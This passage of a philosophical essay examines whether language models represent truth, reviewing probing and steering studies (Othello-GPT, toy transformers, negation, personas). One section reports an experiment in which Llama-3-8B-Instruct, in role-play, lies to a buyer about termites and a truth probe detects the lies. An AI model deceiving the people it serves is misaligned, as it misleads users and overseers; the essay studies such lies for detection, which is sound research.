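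An alternative that is harder to rule out is that the model's state represents *all* legal continuations to the end of the game. This corresponds to the second version of the continuation reading, on which the truth direction concerns the text that comes afterwards. The stricter tests by Vafa and colleagues use a theorem from formal language theory, which treats two sequences as reaching the same state if exactly the same continuations are allowed after both. In Othello, this makes the board and the set of continuations almost the same thing. The exception is finished games, where boards differ but no moves can follow, so the model has nothing left to predict. The experiments therefore favour the view that the state represents the board rather than just the legal next moves, but they don't show whether it represents the board or all legal continuations. This hardly matters for Othello, for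 much the same reason that Bergman thinks indeterminacy is harmless in the case of the frog.

The distality problem is whether the state represents the board or the list of moves the model used to compute it. Different lists can lead to the same position, so the state of a square stays constant while the input varies, just as the toad's response stays constant while the image on its retina varies. This variation was present throughout training, which meets Balthazar's restriction. The unreachable boards also suggest that the state represents the board. No legal list of moves leads to them, so the altered state could not accurately describe such a list, but it could describe a board because anyone could set out the discs that way by hand. The model's predictions also fit that board.

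The experiments show at most that the model's state represents the position that the recorded moves produce under the rules. They don't show that it represents a physical board. A computer program generated the 20 million random games, so there was no physical board. And if someone playing a real game put a disc on F5 but the scorekeeper wrote down F6, the model's state would represent a disc on F6.

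### Whether prediction selects for the board

The experiments show that the model has a state that tracks the board, and that the model uses this state. On a teleosemantic theory, it also matters why the model has it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on moves alone may give the state the history that such a theory requires. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it fulfils by doing so. They argue that the most efficient way to predict tokens in game records is to learn the rules, so training also gives the model the function of predicting legal moves from a position. Success at that function depends on something outside language, because the rules are about discs and squares.

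A model predicts moves better if it tracks the board. Suppose 30 squares are empty, 10 of them are legal moves, and each of the 10 is equally likely to come next. A model that tracks only which squares are empty can do no better than assign each a probability of 1/30, for a loss of $\ln 30 \approx 3.40$. A model that also tracks the colours of the pieces can assign each legal move 1/10, for a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Because getting the colours right lowers the loss, training favours parameters that keep track of them.

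One objection is that the rules of a game resemble the meaning of "and" or "or", which depends only on how the words relate to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that discs and positions belong to the game, not to its notation. They present the argument about games as speculative and put more weight on models trained further for accuracy. They are still tentative in a later blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, where they limit the claim to formally constrained domains such as board games.

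Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that even a model of the world built during training would have a different standard of correctness from a belief. If I believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant and I'm not, my belief is wrong, but I can imagine being the head chef without making a mistake. A belief is correct if it is true, whereas the states of a model trained only on text serve to help assign the right probabilities to tokens. A false but simple picture of the world might serve that purpose better than a true one, and in their view its falsehood would then not be a flaw.

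Othello-GPT may represent some squares wrongly without being penalized in training. Late in the game the probes read the board less accurately, but the model still predicts legal moves. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether it doesn't compute the full board because legal moves can be predicted without it, or whether it can't compute the full board and predicts moves another way. In either case, a wrong square that does not affect the predictions has not raised the training loss, and Hofweber and colleagues would not count it as a defect.

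Goldstein and Levinstein take up Herrmann and Levinstein's point about human evolution, that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training can select for the ability to track features of the world. Training differs from natural selection in that mutations are random, while training adjusts the parameters specifically to lower the loss. They think teleosemantics can apply despite this difference, because both processes make clear what the system is for.

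This doesn't fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who grant that a true model of the world would probably help with prediction but argue that helping is then the only standard. That argument seems to prove too much. Pumping blood was only a means to survival and reproduction, yet a heart that stops pumping is defective even in an animal that has already had its young. If a means can set a standard for hearts, it can set one for a state that training preserved because it matched the board. A narrower objection remains, because a state has truth as its standard only where being true made it useful, and a false state will sometimes be just as useful or more so.

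Hofweber and colleagues also allow an exception. They think truth may become the standard if someone selects the training text because it is true, but not if the text merely happens to be true. Li and colleagues generated the 20 million games so that every move would be legal. This is close enough to the exception that Hofweber and colleagues' argument may not apply to Othello-GPT, even though a list of moves isn't a set of true statements.

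### Resemblance that does some work

Li and colleagues also plotted the directions that their probes had found for the squares, and the plot roughly followed the grid of the board. This resemblance alone doesn't show that the model contains a map of the board, as Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A *structural correspondence* pairs inner states with outside things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. Such pairings are very easy to find. The distances between some points in a frog's brain activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent the asteroids.

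Williams therefore follows Shea in requiring that the system exploit the correspondence. Later processing must respond to the relations among the inner states, and the system's success at some task must depend on how well those relations match the relations in the outside world. In rats, for example, certain brain cells fire when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. Some models of navigation propose that the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest route. If so, the rat would find better routes when the pattern more closely matched the layout of its surroundings.

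This leads to a worry that Williams calls text-boundedness. A rat's task is to get somewhere, but a model that only takes in and puts out text appears to have only textual tasks. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that kept completing "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would fail at naming capitals but succeed at predicting text. Williams thinks the model's training history determines which of these is its task. If it was trained only on the next-token objective, its task is prediction, because whether a likely continuation was false would have made no difference to its training.

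Some of the model's inner states may still be about things other than text. A model might start from the real relation between countries and capitals and then adjust its answer, for example when the text so far suggests that the writer is bad at geography. Or it might rely directly on which names occur together. Williams proposes a test for cases where the real capital differs from the city most often named with the country. Australia may be one, if people mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers would alter the activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved the model's predictions more.

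Experiments have so far tested this only in part. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models worse at naming its country. Williams points out that they scored the answers for geographical accuracy, although the models had been trained only to predict text. They also didn't compare the drop in performance with the effect of changing how closely the activations matched word statistics.

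Othello-GPT meets Williams's condition more clearly than any of these, at least for individual squares. The interventions did not test whether the model uses the grid-like arrangement of the directions. Its task is purely textual, but whether a predicted move is legal depends on the board, and changing how the model represents a square changes which moves it predicts. A purely textual task can therefore depend on something other than text. However, Williams's test needs two structures that can differ, and in this game the board fixes which moves can follow, so there is no counterpart to the Sydney case.

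### Rules that never fail

Goldstein and Levinstein think Othello-GPT represents the board, but they question how much the game can show. They say its rules work much like a grammar, allowing some moves and forbidding others, so it isn't clear that learning them resembles learning about physical processes.

A more important difference for the truth direction is that the moves determine the board position under the rules, whatever the players believe. Given a list of legal moves, the probability of the resulting position is exactly 1, which meets Dretske's strict definition of indication. Sentences are not tied to the facts in this way, since a million people can write that bats are blind even though bats can see.

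Suppose two people play Othello blindfold, calling out their moves, and nobody corrects them when they misremember the board. Each move then depends on the board the player has in mind. Most moves are legal, but some are legal only on that remembered board. A model trained on many such games would still predict moves better if it tracked the real position, since the players usually remember it. It would do better still if it also tracked where they tend to go wrong, because the next-token objective rewards predicting illegal moves as much as legal ones. If a probe found a state that matched the real board in most games, we would need the games with mistakes to tell whether it represented that board or the one the players had in mind.

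## A small transformer that develops a truth direction

Unlike Othello's rules, which never fail, sentences are often false. To study how false sentences affect a model, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a tiny language and chose how often its sentences would be false. They then trained small *transformers* (the design behind nearly all large language models) on it and watched a truth direction appear. Because they wrote the data and ran the training themselves, they know everything that went into forming this direction.

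### A hidden bit

They start from the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. To build this into their language, they made every example four tokens long, in the form $x\ y\ x'\ y'$. Here $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "Churchill's nationality", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "British". A fixed table $g$ gives each subject one correct attribute.

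For each example, a program draws a hidden bit $T$, which is 1 with probability $\rho$. If $T = 1$, both attributes come from the table, and the example might read "Churchill's nationality, British, the capital of France, Paris". If $T = 0$, the program picks both attributes at random from the full list of 512, which might give "Churchill's nationality, Rome, the capital of France, Swedish". The model never receives $T$, but it can infer it from the first pair. A random pick would be "British" only once in 512 times, so seeing "British" after "Churchill's nationality" makes it almost certain that $T = 1$.

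Suppose a model has memorised the table but ignores this clue. When it predicts the fourth token, the best it can do is to give the table's attribute a probability of about $\rho$ and spread the remaining $1-\rho$ evenly over all $A$ attributes. For a long list of attributes, its average loss at that token is

$$-\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{A} = H(\rho) + (1-\rho)\log A,$$

where $H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$ is the *binary entropy* of $\rho$, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no matter is. A model that tracks $T$ can give the table's attribute a probability of 1 when $T = 1$, for a loss of zero. When $T = 0$ it still has to guess among $A$ attributes, for a loss of $\log A$. Its average loss is $(1-\rho)\log A$, so tracking the bit saves exactly $H(\rho)$.

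In bits (logarithms to base 2), the saving is 0.72 at $\rho = 0.8$. With 512 attributes, this reduces the loss at the fourth token from about 2.52 bits to 1.80. The saving is greatest at $\rho = 0.5$, where it is 1 bit. It is only 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, because a model that always predicts the true attribute is seldom wrong there.

### How the model detects a mismatch

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a version simple enough to analyze. It has one layer, which averages what it computes from the tokens so far. Each token has its own coordinate in the activation, and training changes only one matrix.

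After training, when the matrix receives a subject, it adds the coordinate of the attribute that the table gives that subject and subtracts the subject's own coordinate. When it receives an attribute, it adds the coordinate of the subject that has that attribute and subtracts the attribute's own. These additions and subtractions cancel if "British" follows "Churchill's nationality", but if "Rome" follows it, they fall on four different coordinates, so the vector is longer.

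The model then *normalises* the vector, dividing it by its length. Suppose that all the additions and subtractions have size 1, so that averaging over two tokens reduces them to $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The vector at the second token also has two coordinates that always equal 1, one for the token itself and one for its position. For a true pair, everything else cancels and the squared length is $1 + 1 = 2$. For a false pair, four coordinates of size $\tfrac{1}{2}$ remain, and the squared length is $2 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 3$. The position coordinate is 1 in both cases before normalisation. Afterwards it is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ for a true pair and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ for a false one, so a cut-off at 0.64 separates all the true pairs from the false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear boundary could separate them at that token.

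Normalisation also improves the prediction of the fourth token. After a true pair, the attribute that the table gives the second subject has clearly the highest score, and dividing by a small length increases its lead. After a false pair, that attribute ties with the one the first subject should have had, and dividing by a larger length shrinks both scores. This spreads out the model's probabilities, which lowers the loss when the next attribute is random.

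In this model, then, the truth direction indicates whether the attribute in the text matches the one the model has stored for that subject.

### Memorising first

The researchers next trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$. The model memorised the table within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples. At that stage it gave the table's attribute a probability near 1 even in examples that began with a falsehood. A linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million examples, of which about 10,000 were false. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the table's attribute a lower probability in false examples.

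The delay isn't surprising, because a model can't detect a mismatch with the table before it has stored the table, and at $\rho = 0.99$ detecting one reduces the loss very little. Higher values of $\rho$ made the delay longer. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order in more conventional transformers with two, five and nine layers, trained on pairs of English sentences about topics such as where people work.

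The evidence from full-sized models is more mixed. EleutherAI published snapshots of its model Pythia-6.9B from throughout training. At step 1,000, the model completed fewer than 1% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true did no better than guessing. By step 10,000, it completed 55% of the facts, and the probe scored 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. At the end of training, the figures were 88% and 0.83. Memorising was ahead of the truth direction for much of training, but the two rose together, with no sudden second phase. The researchers also found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and the Pythia results give no reason to think that large models use it.

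They also tested a prediction of the hypothesis on Meta's Llama-3-8B. They gave it sentences about which language a person speaks and measured the probability of the correct language. This probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones, for example 0.18 instead of 0.80. They then found a truth direction by subtracting averages, as Marks and Tegmark do, and added three times that vector to the activations in layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

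These results show that the model responds to errors in the preceding text, and that changing the direction changes its predictions. They don't favour any of the three interpretations, because all three predict this behaviour.

### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

Everything so far depends on false statements occurring together. If they were scattered at random through the training text, one falsehood would not help predict the next, and tracking truth would not reduce the model's loss. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clustering in a collection of 71,274 mentions of events, which annotators had labelled as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. They treated the second label, which applied to 2.09% of the mentions, as "false". If these mentions were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article both had the label would be 0.00044. The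 actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

However, the label records whether an event happened according to the text, while this argument requires it to record whether the sentence is true. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which produced the labels, told its annotators to judge each event from the text alone, without outside knowledge. In one of its examples, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The stopping is labelled as an event that certainly didn't happen, but the sentence about it may be true. Conversely, if an article stated as fact that the moon landing was staged, the staging would be labelled as an event that happened.

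The clustering may therefore have nothing to do with falsehood. An article about a cancelled concert tour will mention several concerts that never took place. Such articles are common in this collection. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but they come from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which took the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about major events, including 255 about concert tours and 1,458 about military conflicts. Wikipedia is also a poor place to study how false statements cluster, because its editors try to remove them.

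The hypothesis may still be right, since Llama-3-8B responds to false sentences as we would expect if its training text had this pattern. But that evidence is indirect, and the direct evidence is about events that the text itself describes as not having happened.

### What the training favoured

Even if falsehoods cluster, that would not show that training favours a state that represents truth. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that in the artificial language, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows a subject. If they had entered "French" for Churchill in the table, the model would have learned in the same way, and "British" would have been on the false side of the truth direction.

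The theories of content that philosophers developed for the frog disagree about what the state represents here, but none of them makes the state about Churchill. On Neander's theory, it represents what the model has come to respond to, which is a match between the attribute and the table. On Millikan's, it represents whatever has to hold for the next step to succeed, which is roughly that the next attribute will also come from the table. In one of every 512 false examples, the random draw happens to produce the right attribute, and the state is then correct on Neander's theory but mistaken on Millikan's.

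In the artificial language, true attributes follow a rule and false ones are random, but errors in real text often follow a rule too. Suppose that the false examples used a second table, $h$, so that Churchill was always French in them. A model that ignored $T$ would divide its probability between the two tables' attributes, for a loss of $H(\rho)$. A model that tracked $T$ would have no loss, so tracking $T$ would reduce the loss by the same amount as before. At $\rho = 0.5$, true and false examples would be equally common and equally regular. A model could learn to tell the two groups apart, but nothing in the data would identify either as the true one. We could call the result a truth direction only because we know from other sources that Churchill was British.

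In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested something close to this. He trained models from scratch on thousands of mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the combined probability of that solution and all the wrong ones his program could have generated. This share would be 50% for a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. For a model with 86 million parameters, it was 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when one false rule produced all the errors of a given type. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the length of the answers. When he raised the proportion of solutions that came from a consistent false rule to 60%, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

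In models with up to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied how easily a model could predict *which* error would appear. When a single visible digit in the problem determined the error, the correct solution's share fell to 43–45%, compared with 54–57% for random errors. This may only mean that the models were less confident of the correct solution, which still had a higher probability than the particular error in the data. One false rule of a different construction was an exception to the main result and did lose ground to the truth. Krestnikov has withdrawn his earlier explanation, that models prefer whichever answers they can describe most briefly, and he measured only outputs, not activations. Still, his results suggest that the next-token objective mostly favours what is predictable, and that truth has an advantage mainly where errors are random.

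### Careful and careless writers

In ordinary text, unlike in these two artificial cases, people who are right about most things share some misconceptions. Imagine a collection of documents, 80% by careful writers and 20% by careless ones. The same fraction of each group's documents discusses the tongue, and the misconception is that we taste sweetness only at its tip.

In the first version of the collection, the textbooks have it wrong. Careful writers who discuss the tongue state the misconception 90% of the time, while careless ones, who haven't read the textbooks, state it 10% of the time. If a document states it, the probability that its writer is careful is

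$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.72}{0.74} \approx 0.97.$$

In the second version, the textbooks have been corrected and the misconception survives mostly as hearsay. Careful writers state it 5% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time. The same calculation gives $0.04/(0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25$.

Suppose that careful writers are right about other matters 95% of the time and careless ones 50% of the time. Before a document mentions the tongue, its next claim has an 86% chance of being right. After the misconception, the chance is 94% in the first collection and 61% in the second. A model trained on the first collection therefore lowers its loss by treating the misconception like a true statement, while a model trained on the second does so by treating it like a false one, even though the misconception is false in both. The accurate statement has the opposite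 effect. In the first collection, a document that gets the tongue right has only a 31% chance of coming from a careful writer, so the model can lower its loss by moving a true sentence toward the false side.

This is evidence for a version of the belief reading in which the relevant writers are the reliable ones, or for the version of the continuation reading in which the state concerns the text that comes next. A defender of the truth reading could answer that careful writers form a group only because they check things. Someone who is right about vaccines is more likely to be right about the moon because the same habits help them get the facts right on both. Truth would then be part of why the direction helps with prediction.

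That is a good explanation of why such a group exists, but it doesn't mean the direction represents truth. A direction that follows careful writers lowers the loss just as much when they agree and are wrong as when they agree and are right.

The truth reading is more plausible for text that records facts independently of anyone's beliefs, because knowing the truth then helps a model predict the text in a way that knowing the writers' beliefs doesn't. For example, students might write in a notebook that the heavier ball will land first, then copy down two equal times from a stopwatch. A model predicts those times better if it has the physics right than if it shares the students' opinion. None of the experiments above included such text, so they don't show how much it contributes to a real model's truth direction, or whether a model would use that direction to predict the times.

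### Personas

Joshi and colleagues' account resembles the example of careful and careless writers, but gives style a larger role. They call a source of text, such as the BBC, an *agent*, and a group of agents that share features a *persona*. No agent is right about everything, so a model can develop a general notion of truth only by connecting agents that are reliable on different subjects.

Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, questions that invite a common misconception, and fitted probes to its activations before it began to answer. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with a score of about 65%, which was better than guessing. There was no answer yet whose truth the probe could detect. The researchers suggest that the probe picks up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, which is information about the kind of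 text the model is dealing with.

They also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. Since the training questions gave no information about the test questions, the researchers infer that a shared persona controls the answers on many subjects.

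To find out what the training text must be like for this to happen, they invented arithmetic operators with two interpretations each, so that 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1, and chose at random which interpretation to call true. Every equation begins with a token that names the agent that produced it. In one version, two agents used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no persona existed. Probes could predict whether the model would answer truthfully in both versions, but they generalised better to new operators in the first.

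A related experiment tested an agent that had been truthful about three operators and had never used a fourth. In a world with a truthful persona, the model gave the fourth operator's true answer a high probability for this agent. Without one it favoured the false answer, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator. Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever agent the equation named. The model seems to compute both and then use the persona to choose between them. (Something similar may happen when a user tells a model to play a character.)

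In the version with two agents of each kind, the truthful and untruthful agents are mirror images, like the two tables above. The probe distinguishes two groups of agents, and only the researchers' random choice makes one of them truthful. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that a model can group truthful agents by some features, which may be spurious. They also define truthful text as text consistent with the facts that most experts in a field agree on, so even a perfect result would be compatible with the view that the direction represents what experts believe.

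Ravfogel and colleagues removed the clues that a persona might depend on. Their examples have no style or named agents, so the model can tell true examples from false ones only by comparing an attribute with the one it has memorised. A truth direction can therefore develop from the content of claims alone. In real text, a model also has clues from style and named agents, and these can conflict with the content. A falsehood written in the style of an encyclopedia should fall on the true side if the direction depends mostly on style, and on the false side if it depends mostly on comparison with memorised facts.

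### Whether gradient descent gives anything a function

To apply a teleosemantic theory to any of these models, we have to assume that training can give an inner state a function. The training procedure, *gradient descent*, differs from natural selection because it changes a single set of parameters step by step, without offspring or rivals. Neander's definition of a biological function refers to ancestors and genes, which a model doesn't have.

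However, several teleosemantic theories accept learning as a source of functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying. On his view, it is enough that things persist or disappear because of their effects, as when useful connections between brain cells survive and useless ones are lost.

Gradient descent seems to meet Garson's condition. The parameters that detect a mismatch grow because detecting mismatches lowers the loss. Ravfogel and colleagues also used *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a mechanism that no longer helped would slowly fade.

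Unlike random mutation, gradient descent calculates which changes would help. But it bases this calculation on the model's actual performance on training batches, and after the first few steps it strengthens a mechanism that has already been lowering the loss. If learning counts, gradient descent seems similar enough to count too.

Ravfogel and colleagues' results also show why it matters how a state arose. When training could change every parameter, a truth direction appeared if one example in a thousand was false, but not if all the examples were true. With only true examples, the model learned to ignore the first pair, which carried no information about the second. The direction therefore exists partly because tracking $T$ reduces the model's loss, which is the kind of explanation a function requires. But in the simplest version, where the layer has to average over all the tokens, true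 and false pairs separated even when every training example was true. With no false examples to help with, the separation was a by-product of how the model stored the table, much as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping. A probe could classify statements equally well in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the direction has the function of tracking anything.

Functions can also come from design. A fuel gauge has the function of showing the fuel level because someone made it to do that. A talk abstract from Umeå University applies teleosemantics to Word2Vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, and raises the question of how far intentions determine the functions of such artefacts. If developers want a model that knows the facts, perhaps its truth direction has the function of tracking those facts. A theory of how anything comes to have content can't rely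 on developers' intentions, since intentions already have content, but a model's states might still get their content from people, as a gauge's do.

But nobody designed the truth direction. Developers chose the next-token objective and the text, and many of them didn't know such a direction would form. Their wish for an accurate model may give the whole model a purpose, but it doesn't change which parameters the objective strengthens. In the tongue example, two developers with the same wish could train on the two collections and get directions that put the same sentence on opposite sides.

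## Statements whose truth and probability come apart

In the simplest version of the continuation reading, the direction represents how well a statement fits the training text. To test this, researchers need statements that are true but unlikely, or false but likely. The easiest way to make them is to insert the word "not".

### Early probes and the word "not"

Truth probes did poorly in the first such test. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had fitted probes to statements on subjects such as animals, companies and general science, few of which contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on Meta's 60-layer LLaMA 30b, and then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At layer 56, a probe fitted to the other subjects classified 82.1% of the science statements correctly, but only 37.3% of the negated ones.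 When they added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to 56.8%. Guessing would give about 50%.

A probe that had learned nothing relevant would be guessing, and would score higher than 37.3%. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same label as the original, and would score about 18%. The actual probe's score was between these two. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in general. An obvious candidate is how closely the things named in the statement are associated in text.

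### Sets in which the truth is unlikely

Marks and Tegmark designed their experiments later that year with this failure in mind. They used fixed templates to write statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), and made negated versions of the first two sets. They also measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for the plain city statements and 0.95 for the plain Spanish ones. For the negated sets it was −0.63 and −0.89, meaning that true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. A direction that tracked probability would therefore do well on the plain sets and badly on the negated ones.

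Marks and Tegmark also built a set of 10,000 texts to isolate probability from truth. A smaller model generated passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either its most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. Probes trained to distinguish the likely endings from the unlikely ones were accurate on the plain Spanish statements, but did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability conflict. Probes trained on both plain and negated city statements did better on negated Spanish statements than probes trained on plain city statements alone. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the models represent something related to truth beyond the plausibility of text, and this seems right.

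Their most striking transfer result is weaker evidence on this point. In the two larger models they tested, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the plain Spanish statements correctly. The two subjects have nothing in common, but likelihood alone would also separate the true Spanish statements from the false ones almost perfectly.

The size of the model mattered too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". A state that represented whether the first number is bigger would produce this pattern, because the first number is bigger in true "larger than" statements and in false "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along the same direction.

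### Moving a statement along the direction

Marks and Tegmark then changed the model's activations. They gave it two Spanish translations, one labelled "TRUE" and one "FALSE", followed by a third with no label. When the third was false, they added the truth direction to its activations and measured how far the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" moved toward its normal value for true statements. Suppose this difference is normally −0.60 for false statements and 0.60 for true ones, and adding the direction raises it from −0.60 to 0.42. The effect is then $(0.42 + 0.60)/(0.60 + 0.60) = 0.85$. An effect of 0 means the difference did not change, and an effect of 1 means it reached its normal value for true statements. They also ran the reverse experiment, subtracting the direction from the activations of true statements.

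The table gives the effects for directions found by subtracting averages.

| Texts used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

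The truth reading doesn't easily explain the last row. A direction derived only from likely and unlikely endings made the smaller model treat false translations as true far more readily than the direction from number comparisons did. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it worked so well, but suggested that the reason may be the close match between truth and probability in the Spanish statements. If so, the experiment is a poor test of the continuation reading, because it used only those statements. The clearest difference is in the larger model, where directions from factual statements were much more effective than the one from likely endings at making the model treat true statements as false.

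### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes fitted to plain statements fail on negated ones. They approximated the activation of a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The *general* direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The *polarity-sensitive* direction $t_P$ points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are therefore on the same side along $t_P$, which looks very much like a record of whether Paris and France go together.

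Suppose $\mu$ is zero, $t_G$ has length 1 along one axis and $t_P$ has length 2 along another. True plain statements lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). True negated statements lie at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2). Subtracting the average of the false plain statements from the average of the true ones gives the direction (2, 4). True negated statements then score $2 \times 1 + 4 \times (-2) = -6$ and false ones score 6, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If $t_P$ also had length 1, both would score 0 and the probe could not distinguish them. If $t_P$ were shorter than $t_G$, the probe would get them all right.

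All three cases seem to occur at different depths of the same model. Poulis and colleagues measured how much truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explains about 0.38 of it and $t_G$ about 0.10, which is why early-layer probes reverse the labels of negated statements. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about 0.33. By the middle layers $t_G$ dominates, and the reversal disappears. The model seems to represent first whether the city and the country belong together, and only later what the sentence says about them.

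Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to weak models, not to bad probes. They fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes did better than guessing on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any score better than guessing as a success and looked at only one layer of each model. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so probes on a later layer might have done better.

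When Bürger and colleagues fitted $t_G$ to both plain and negated statements, it separated true from false with a score of 0.98 out of 1. A probe based on $t_G$, fitted only to English statements, also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". On German translations, the probe was only a few percentage points less accurate than on the English originals.

A model can still give wrong answers in cases that such a direction classifies correctly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions from six benchmarks, with and without negation. The models often gave the same answer to a question and its negation.

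### Lies that the model wrote itself

Bürger and colleagues also tested their probe on text that was false but likely in its context. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 26 role-playing scenarios, each written both with and without a reason to lie. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites. When a buyer asks about insects, the agent replies that it doesn't know of any. The probe had learned only from simple factual statements, but it classified 93.8% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies correctly.

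This result is stronger evidence against the simple continuation reading than the negated statements are. The model generated the lies itself, so they were reasonably likely text at that point, yet they fell on the false side. The experiment is small, though, and one of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. The prompt also mentions the termites, so the probe may have detected a conflict between the reply and the earlier text, as it would if the direction represented consistency with the document.

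### What comes before the statement

If the direction represents truth, unrelated text in front of a statement should make no difference. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), using school science questions. One question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The model reads relevant premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then a sentence stating that one of the answers is correct. In Llama-2-7B, a probe fitted to examples without premises gave an average probability of 0.78 to answers the premises supported and 0.24 to answers they contradicted.

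But irrelevant text shifted the probe's output about as much as the real premises did. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the average shift was 1.04 times as large, and with unrelated sentences it was 0.90 times. Fitting a probe to examples that included premises reduced these ratios only to 0.43 and 0.56 in one of the best layers.

These shifts are errors if the direction represents truth, because a line of gibberish doesn't change when the days are shortest in New York. But some of them might be correct if it represents likely text, since a page that begins with gibberish may be less likely to continue accurately. We can't tell from these figures which reading is better, because they give the size of each shift but not whether it was toward true or toward false. It would help to know whether gibberish moves correct answers toward the false side or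 moves them in no consistent direction.

The researchers also gave the model text that called a correct premise incorrect. A model could rely on its own assessment of the premise or on the text's claim. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-trained version relied more on the text's claim than the version without that training. The truth score of a statement may therefore depend partly on what the document has claimed. In a further test on Llama-2-13B, moving the premises back along the direction lowered the probability of the answers that followed from them by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the direction plays some part in how the model draws conclusions, rather than only reflecting conclusions reached elsewhere.

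### Cities that don't exist

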